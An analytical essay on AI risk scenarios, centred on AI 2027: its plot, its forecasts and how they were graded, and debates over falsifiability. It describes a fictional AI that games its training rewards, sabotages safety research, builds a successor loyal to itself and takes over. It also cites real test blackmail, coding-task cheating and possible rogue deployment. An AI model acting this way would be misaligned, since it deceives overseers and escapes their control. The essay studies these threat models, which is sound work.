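# What AI Risk Scenarios Do for the People Who Write Them

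## AI risk scenarios, the people who write them, and three things a scenario can do

An AI risk scenario is a story about the future in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, or nearly does. The author starts from the present and works forward, event by event, until people lose control of the technology or narrowly keep it. For decades such stories circulated mostly among specialists. In April 2025 one of them, *AI 2027*, reached a much larger public, and readers disagreed about its purpose. Many argued over the year in its title. Others valued it as a clear picture of the danger, whatever the year, and some objected that it made the future look settled.

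### Scenario, forecast, narrative

Much of that disagreement comes from confusing scenarios, forecasts and narratives. A scenario is a step-by-step account of how events could unfold. A forecast is a claim about the future that people can score because it includes a date, a quantity or a probability. A narrative is looser than either. It is a pattern that assigns roles and meanings, such as who is chasing whom and what counts as winning, and people apply it to the past as readily as to the future.

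*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains a forecast, a small scenario and a narrative. The forecast is that the AI coding agents of mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. Anyone could check it against the scores that summer. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal an American company's best model, the president responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Each event leads to the next. The underlying narrative is an arms race in which whoever slows down loses. No test score could refute that narrative, and another author could use it for a quite different sequence of events.

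A scenario can therefore contain many forecasts, but as a whole it is an odd sort of forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that detail gives people something to test and build on but makes a statement less likely to come true. So the team chose what it thought most likely on the big points and filled in the rest knowing that each detail was improbable. Lifland recalled odds of perhaps 10% or 20% for the goals that the AI ends up with.

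The team also could not simply pick the most likely event at every step. If each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event, as Lifland supposed, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, so a story assembled from the most likely months would contain no extraordinary events. Yet over the sixty months or so that *AI 2027* covers, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. Lifland suspects that he and his co-authors still included too few such events.

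### The AI safety community and its stories

Most people who write AI risk scenarios belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, forecasters, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The closest thing to a list of its members is the list of about eighty reviewers that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, thanks on its *About Us* page. The list includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI; the philosopher William MacAskill; and safety researchers at AI companies. It also includes Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, so not everyone on it necessarily shares the community's outlook. Members of the community tend to worry that people will build AI more capable than themselves before they know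 how to give it acceptable goals.

The community's best-known stories have grown more detailed. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, but he described few of the events involved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller story in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI improves itself, hides its aims while it is weak, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, doubted that failure would come as a single coup like this. In his essay "What failure looks like" (2019), institutions pursue whatever they can measure and slowly lose the ability to pursue what they wanted, while AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy until some crisis makes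 many of them fail at once.

*AI 2027* draws on all of these and adds a month-by-month timeline, numbers and a cast of characters. Lifland complained that people in the earlier literature talked of an AI takeover without "gaming out what that would actually look like".

### What happens in *AI 2027*

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024 and had published a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. His co-authors were Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the research institute RAND; Thomas Larsen, founder of an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI chips; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them easier to read.

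The plot opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which impress in demonstrations but do ordinary work badly. The leading developer is OpenBrain, an American company that Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain bets on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistance. China, short of chips, pools its researchers and concentrates its computing power in one guarded zone. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained system, of OpenBrain's model Agent-2.

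In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human engineer, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it at once. By September, 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals other than those its makers tried to give it, because its training rewarded answers that merely looked honest as well as honest ones. Researchers find that Agent-4 does better on some safety work when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been using its abilities to sabotage that work. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

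The story splits here. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and by the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Agent-5 wins officials over with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. It directs a boom in robot factories, and in 2029 it makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2030 the resulting AI releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone.

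In the "slowdown" ending, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined team returns to a design that reasons in readable text, which lets overseers catch bad intentions as they form. The resulting superintelligence is loyal to the committee, so its few members hold power over everyone else, which they happen to use mostly well. China's weaker, misaligned AI settles for resources in distant space.

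The team wrote one period at a time, asking "what would happen next", and several times scrapped the whole story and started again. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team drew on trend lines, comments from over a hundred people, and about 25 tabletop exercises (the site's pages disagree about the number). In each exercise, 8 to 14 players act out the crisis over four hours. The team finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending from the same premises to show a more hopeful way things could go.

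*AI 2027* states that its aim is "predictive accuracy" and that it recommends nothing, but its headline year was not the team's median estimate. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that before publication Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that other team members had later dates. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

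### Three functions, from three kinds of futures research

A story about the future can be useful for more than accurate prediction. In *Poststructuralism as method* (1998), the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah sorts the study of the future into three overlapping kinds, a division he first proposed in 1990. Empirical research tries to predict, and its practitioners aim to be disinterested and treat language as a neutral description of the facts. Interpretive research seeks mutual understanding between people who give the same facts different meanings. Critical research tries to create distance from present categories, so that arrangements that seem natural start to look like one possibility among several.

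Inayatullah's example is population. An empirical researcher forecasts how many people there will be, while a critical one asks why officials count "population" and not communities, or why growth rates get more attention than levels of consumption. The same approaches can be applied to AI. An empirical researcher might ask how many months separate automated coding from superintelligence, an interpretive one might ask what an American official and a Chinese engineer each mean by "winning", and a critical one might ask why anyone should think of AI development as a race. Inayatullah prefers to combine all three approaches, though his own method, causal layered analysis, belongs to the critical tradition. A researcher using it reads an issue at four levels, from headlines down to myths.

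He was classifying research, but a scenario is a product that people use, so his division needs some adapting. We can adapt it by asking what readers should gain from each kind of work. Empirical work should give them more accurate expectations, interpretive work a shared picture, and critical work a sense that more futures are possible than they had supposed. A scenario can therefore serve three functions: prediction, shared understanding and the widening of options.

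The last of these fits least well. A scenario could add a practical option, such as a new kind of treaty, without disturbing any category of thought. It could also unsettle every category and leave readers with nothing to do. Inayatullah himself warns that his method can lead to paralysis. Here, widening options means getting people to take more futures seriously or see more actions they could take.

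Each function needs a test that could come out badly.

To test a scenario as a prediction, someone lists its scoreable claims before their dates arrive, then compares them with events and with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that existing trends will continue. The scenario passes if it is more accurate than the baseline. *AI 2027*'s own follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), put reality at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The test covers only claims with dates and numbers, and nobody could check the end of the race ending because nobody survives it.

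The test for shared understanding is to have several readers separately write down the chain of events that leads to the catastrophe and mark the link they find weakest. The scenario passes if the chains match and each reader can say where the others' doubts lie, even if they disagree about how likely the story is. It fails if they share only a date or a feeling of dread.

To test whether a scenario widens their options, readers list the futures they think possible and the actions they think available, once before reading and once after. The scenario passes if the second list has something new on it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains a set of stories that seem well suited to this test. In the first version, companies automate their managers, firms that hold back fall behind, and a web of automated companies eventually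 uses up what humans need to live. Critch then retells it with engineers automated first, and again with banks that modernise instead of being bypassed. Humanity dies out in every version, and the competitive pressure to produce stays constant. A reader who had thought only of fixing or shutting down particular AI systems could now consider intervening on that pressure too. Finding out whether real readers add this to their lists would require evidence beyond the stories themselves.

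### Intended and actual, inside and outside

The AI Futures Project hoped *AI 2027* would do all three. Besides accuracy, it wanted to "spark a broad conversation", which is close to shared understanding, and it tried to widen options by offering $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. Before publication, though, it wrote that so specific a forecast "will inevitably be inaccurate" and presented its stories as something to reason with. In his launch post, Kokotajlo hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

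Hopes of this kind explain why a text looks the way it does, but they are weak evidence of its effect on readers. Soon after the scenario was published, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, discussed it in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She found the story too smooth to engage with, saw nothing in it that she could act on, and thought it made the outcome feel inevitable. A friend of hers in AI safety found it discouraging. Kokotajlo had replied to her that the team did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that a positive vision and policy proposals would come later. (The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.) Both accounts can be true, since his is about the team's intentions and hers is about the scenario's effect on her. But Huang is one well-informed reader and may well be untypical.

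People who make a scenario also get something different from it than its readers do. The AI Futures Project says that writing the story and running the exercises forced the team to be far more concrete than usual and gave it a much better sense of the strategic landscape. In Lifland's most telling example, the team tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, within two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable. The attempt taught them how narrow they thought the path to a good outcome was, which a reader of the two published endings can easily miss. The team also explored and discarded many other branches. Each test therefore has to be run separately on the makers and on outsiders, because passing with one group is weak evidence of passing with the other.

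Lifland's own account of the reception suggests that, among outsiders, *AI 2027* did well at building shared understanding but badly at prompting further work. He thinks many of the people who came to AI safety through it have a clearer picture of the threat than they would have had by another route. He was disappointed, though, by how little good work others built on it. Some people submitted alternative scenarios, and these "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped", despite the prize money and attention.

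The favourable half of this is an author's impression of his own readers, not a survey result, so it deserves somewhat less weight. The unfavourable half is easier to believe because it goes against his interest, but it has more than one possible explanation. A vivid story may have crowded out rivals in readers' minds, or $2,500 may have been too little for the kind of work that had taken his own team more than a year. The next notable variation came from inside the group. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind it, because several real companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026.

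## Scenarios as predictions

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. Paul Christiano was once asked why so few people write concrete accounts of how AI could end in catastrophe, and he offered several guesses, beginning with "Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong." He thought people therefore doubt that a concrete story is useful and write something more abstract. He added that publishing a story is demoralising when a reader with the right background will spot the flaw and may hold it against the writer's whole view.

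### The conjunction problem

The case against treating detailed scenarios as predictions has six steps:

1. A scenario comes true only if every event in it happens.
2. Adding an uncertain event to a scenario makes the whole less likely.
3. A scenario detailed enough to be worth reading contains many uncertain events.
4. So a detailed scenario is improbable, even if each event in it looks likely.
5. Readers judge a story by how well it hangs together, and good details make it hang together better.
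6. So readers tend to believe detailed scenarios more than they should.

Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a reader who finds every step convincing should still expect the scenario not to happen. At 90% a step, the chance is about 35%, and at 70% it is under 3%.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied this kind of multiplication to AI risk in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. Multiplying them (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) gave a risk of about 5% by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Such products are very sensitive to changes in their factors, and raising each of the first five numbers by 15% would double the result.

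Carlsmith's phrase "on the assumption that the earlier ones held" matters because the steps of a scenario are rarely independent. In *AI 2027*, the automation of coding, the acceleration of research and the arrival of superintelligence all follow from AI becoming good at AI research. If that happens, most of the later steps become likely together. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions favour the story, and that each of ten steps has a 95% chance if they do and a 65% chance if they don't. Each step on its own still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is ½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰, or about 31%. This is nearly three times the earlier figure, though the story is still more likely false than true.

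Someone more concerned with the catastrophe than the plot can also point out that many plots lead to it. If five independent routes each had an 11% chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. In Critch's stories, for example, humanity dies out whichever industry automates first. This argument supports the warning but not any particular plot, since each of the five stories is still probably false. A sceptic can do the same calculation for the many routes to a tolerable outcome.

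*AI 2027* relies mostly on a different reply, that a story wrong in its details can be right about pace or mechanism. A reader can reject the Chinese spies of February 2027 and still accept that AI research speeds up once AI does much of it. This seems partly right, but it makes the claim harder to check, because a sympathetic reader can find the rhyme Kokotajlo hoped for in almost any outcome. Authors who make this reply need to say in advance which features of the story count.

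### What detail does to a forecaster's judgement

There is good evidence that readers overrate detailed stories. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983 in their paper on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

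Professional forecasters rated an invasion together with a suspension of diplomatic relations as three times as likely as the suspension alone. That cannot be right, since any year with both events is also a year with the suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, so the longer story felt more plausible. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself, and very small probabilities are hard to judge. Still, a gap this large among professionals is a good reason to distrust the confidence that grows as a story gains detail.

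Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, found a related problem when he used scenario exercises to try to make experts more open-minded. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to judge the chances of rival futures for Canada, including one in which Quebec secedes, and having them work through detailed stories of how each might come about. The experts raised their probabilities for the futures they had imagined but did not lower the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Tetlock distinguishes hedgehogs, experts who explain most things through one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and had made better forecasts. The exercises did more harm to the foxes' judgments, because foxes were readier to take each new story seriously.

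Readers of AI risk scenarios could easily make the same mistake. Someone might give 40% to the race ending, 40% to the slowdown ending and 40% to a long stall in AI progress, which adds up to 120%. Writing the rival outcomes side by side would expose the error, but a single vivid scenario doesn't prompt readers to do that. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, wrote that the flourishes in *AI 2027* reminded him of a thriller, and quoted a passage about a president who worries that the AIs will betray him as people have. The passage makes the story easier to picture but no more probable.

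### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

The story also contains dated numbers, and those can be right or wrong whatever happens to the plot. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. Some of their results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
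| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The best SWE-bench score rose much more slowly than predicted, gaining 2.5 points from a starting score of 72%, while the scenario had it gaining 13. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. They then averaged the multipliers and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

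The average score depends on whether one averages individual predictions or categories. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, where reality was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven all scored 1 and the other eight, spread over four categories, all scored 0.5. Averaging the fifteen predictions gives 11 ÷ 15, or 73%. Averaging the five categories gives 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, because computing power counts once instead of seven times. The real figures differ in the same direction, with 58–66% by category against a mean of 75% and a median of 84% by individual prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly prefer the category figure, though it lowers their own score, because they are most unsure how much capability a given amount of computing power produces, and they can track capability directly.

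The multiplier also lets them redate the story. In *AI 2027*, the progress from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, so the same period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

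By July 2026 they had raised the 65% to about 75%, based on preliminary analysis of newer data. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70–90%, but it used a different list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench forecast, and the compute forecasts for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions is defensible, but it means the change from 65% can't be attributed to acceleration alone.

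An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, gave a similar answer. Posted in autumn 2025, it found that everything the scenario had set for August had essentially happened by the end of September, and estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario. The scenario had been out for only five months at the end of August, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of about 83%.

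### What the grades leave out

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the average hides the number on which the whole plot depends. *AI 2027* needs AI to speed up its own development, and its authors gave themselves 17% on this "uplift". Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the low score mostly reflects a changed estimate of the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up research more than they now believe it was. The whole line of uplift over time has therefore shifted down, but its slope is close to what they expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly and that their figure is an educated guess. The reply is fair about the slope, but by their own account they misjudged the present in April 2025, and a forecaster who misreads the current speed will misplace the later dates too.

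Another reader of that blog argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which things go on much as usual until early 2027 and another in which they then change enormously. Accuracy about the first is weak evidence for the second. The critic also wrote that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something more complicated make much the same predictions until very strong AI arrives. Lifland thought there would be telling evidence before then, though it would take careful work to interpret. If the critic is mostly right, even perfectly accurate predictions for 2025 would not have favoured either view.

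Some of the verbal predictions were also easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. By August 2026 they also judged that the chapter in which China pools its AI projects had not come true, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the security level that the scenario gives OpenBrain.

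The most serious omission is a baseline. The multiplier measures how far reality has strayed from the scenario, but not whether the scenario beat a simple extrapolation or an ordinary panel of forecasters. Lifland and Kokotajlo do mention a survey of AI forecasts for 2025. The survey's respondents also guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the best score was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while *AI 2027* came close for the leading company. On this small sample, the scenario looks at least as good as the panel.

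It is also hard to say whose forecast the grade applies to. A sceptic published rival forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, and one of the scenario's authors replied that he agreed with most of them in the median case, because he too had thought the scenario was fast. A year of slow AI progress therefore does not refute him, though a year of fast progress makes the scenario look prescient. It is fairer to judge the authors by the median forecasts they have published since.

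### The authors' moving timelines

Most of those medians are for a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The table's last row is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

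| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The authors moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier three times in a row. Forecasters should revise in response to evidence, but if they are using it fully, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction weakly suggest that the authors were reacting too slowly to new evidence.

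The April change, described in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), came largely from coding "time horizons". The research organisation METR defines an AI's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If growth is exponential, that cut alone removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or some six months at the new rate, which is a large effect for one person's impression of one model.

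In a LessWrong post of June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings together take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, which adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. This version therefore has AI handling tasks of unlimited length within 40 months, almost regardless of how able it was at the start. Titotal objected that the result depended on an assumption with little evidence behind it. The forecasters' own *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* concedes much of this. It lists among the method's "huge weaknesses" that people disagree strongly about how far the trend bends upwards, which can lead to vastly different dates. The forecasters had also published a graph with a mistaken curve. By early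 2026, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

Their preferred method since August 2026 is simpler. They take the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially until the speed-up reaches the level of an Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the speed-up is 2 today, the remainder doubles every 5 months, and the Automated Coder level is 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

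The result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up people's work, which is hard to measure. METR had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 and thought those figures too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. The forecasters found it encouraging that three different methods agreed closely, and the agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing.

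A model with many inputs may depend mostly on one or two of them. Cotra's 2020 forecast, for years the community's standard model of AI timelines, went wrong because of a single input. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, she came close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%.

### METR's assessment, and 2027 again

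In November 2026 new evidence arrived on how much AI is speeding up AI development, which the plot of *AI 2027* depends on. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

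The estimate has weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to messier work. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with access only to the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

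A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

- Capability grows with both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for the total to double its pace.
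- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in labour at about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close, though they may well overestimate it.

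Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* a few days after METR's assessment, under a title that ends with the claim that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. They put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. (Attributing 80% of the excess over the old pace to AI, as METR does, gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.) They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

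The result fit their forecasting model poorly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Events with a 4% probability sometimes happen, and METR could be wrong. Still, if METR is about right, the April 2025 scenario was closer on this central point than the more careful model the same people built afterwards. This is some evidence that a story can be right about a mechanism while missing many details. But it is only one case, and a scenario deliberately set on the fast side would tend to look accurate if progress turned out fast.

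The episode also shows how little anyone could learn from the average grade. In February, critics singled out the authors' score for uplift as the furthest behind. By November, the same group judged that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario. A reader who had taken "65% of the pace" as a summary of the scenario's accuracy would have expected it to be behind.

### Are stories of AI doom unfalsifiable?

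Parts of *AI 2027* can be tested because it gives dated numbers, but critics say that the part people fear most cannot be. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue this at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the answer, since they run the start-up Mechanize and say its opponents tell them their work will destroy the world. Their paper criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods give AIs alien preferences and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable.

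The charge starts from the premise that a theory of how training shapes AI should make predictions about current systems. Millions of people use these systems every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of plotting to poison people, and they think we should dismiss such suspicions unless there is specific evidence of a plot. They also object that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail in tests or cheating on coding tasks, looks human rather than alien. No observation could refute a theory if good behaviour never counts against it and bad behaviour always counts for it.

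Treating bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour is partly justified. Suppose that a trustworthy AI behaves well 99% of the time and an AI with hidden bad aims does so 95% of the time. Someone who starts at 50% for hidden bad aims should go down to 49% after seeing one good act, and up to 83% after seeing one bad act. But if bad acts raise the probability, good acts must lower it, and a great many good acts should lower it a lot, unless the AI behaves well for one common reason, such as knowing that someone is watching. Yudkowsky and Soares need that exception to hold, and researchers can investigate whether it does.

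Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone reposted the essay, raised other objections. One wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and that when researchers induce it in today's models, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought the dispute over "alien" preferences didn't matter, since a person with superhuman power and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous enough. The second objection seems stronger. The first is logically sound, but it doesn't explain how anyone would discover in time that one of these arguments was mistaken.

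*AI 2027* is less exposed to the charge than the book. Its AI goes wrong because training rewards answers that merely look honest, and Barnett and colleagues count such gaming of rewards among the most plausible risks. The scenario also predicts that by late 2025 deployed AIs would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* lists this as a potential counterexample, but the prediction covered only behaviour that users did not provoke, and the paper leaves open how far users had provoked Grok. A comment under its LessWrong copy points out the general difficulty that, unlike a benchmark score, the claim "the model was aligned" cannot be graded until something goes properly wrong.

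More evidence came in spring 2026, when METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This weakens the claim by Barnett and colleagues that there is no specific evidence of hidden bad aims, since an independent group could not rule out the motive in systems already in use. It does not show that any AI wanted to kill anyone, and Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that a motive to cut corners or keep running is thoroughly human.

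The two sides would predict different things. Barnett and colleagues hold that AI will pass through many intermediate stages at which people can see problems and correct them, as they have with earlier models. If they are right, motives of the kind METR described should become rarer as companies patch them, and should stay rare when the models cannot tell that anyone is checking. In *AI 2027*, the problem gets worse undetected until the random-noise test points to Agent-4's sabotage. Researchers can run that test on real models. If AIs come to largely run AI research and show no such hidden loss of effort, the scenario's account of how control is lost will have failed while people are still around to observe it.

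## Scenarios as a source of shared understanding

Researchers who wanted to run the random-noise test on a real model would first have to agree on what *AI 2027* claims about Agent-4. They would not have to agree that the claim is true. People who praise a scenario for creating "shared understanding" often mean agreement of this sort, but the phrase can refer to three different things:

- **Shared vocabulary:** people use the same words for the same things.
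- **Shared beliefs:** people hold similar views about what will happen and how likely it is.
- **Knowing where one disagrees:** each person can name the claim on which they part from the others.

A group can have a shared vocabulary, shared beliefs, or knowledge of one another's doubts without having all three. Two researchers may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while one is thinking of an AI that deceives its makers and the other of Critch's web of automated companies. A policy that reassures one may not reassure the other. Readers can test their vocabulary and their knowledge of one another's doubts by separately writing down the chain of events and marking its weakest link. This test leaves out shared beliefs, because a whole group can believe the same wrong thing.

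### Wrong maps and museum specimens

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick offered a well-known explanation of how an inaccurate account can still help people. In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), he described how people in a confusing situation build an account of it that is good enough to act on. He called this sensemaking, and thought that plausibility mattered more to it than accuracy. His favourite example was a Hungarian army unit lost in the snow in the Alps. One soldier found a map in his pocket, the men calmed down, and they walked back to camp, where an officer noticed that the map showed the Pyrenees. (Weick took the story from a poem, and it may never have happened.)

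The wrong map helped because it got the soldiers moving, and they could then check each turn against the slopes in front of them. Parts of *AI 2027* could help in the same way. A company that guards its model weights because the scenario has spies stealing them in February 2027 will be better protected even if the spies come a year later. But nobody could correct a mistake after the scenario's race ending. Weick's argument is therefore a good defence of relying on a scenario only when mistakes show up early, do little harm and can be reversed.

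In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of how people cooperate without agreeing, based on the early years of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Trappers brought in animals for money, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and the museum's director wanted evidence about how environments shape species. They did not have to agree on why the specimens mattered, because the director had everyone record the same details about each animal, such as where and when they caught it. Star and Griesemer called the specimens boundary objects, meaning things that different groups use together but interpret in their own ways.

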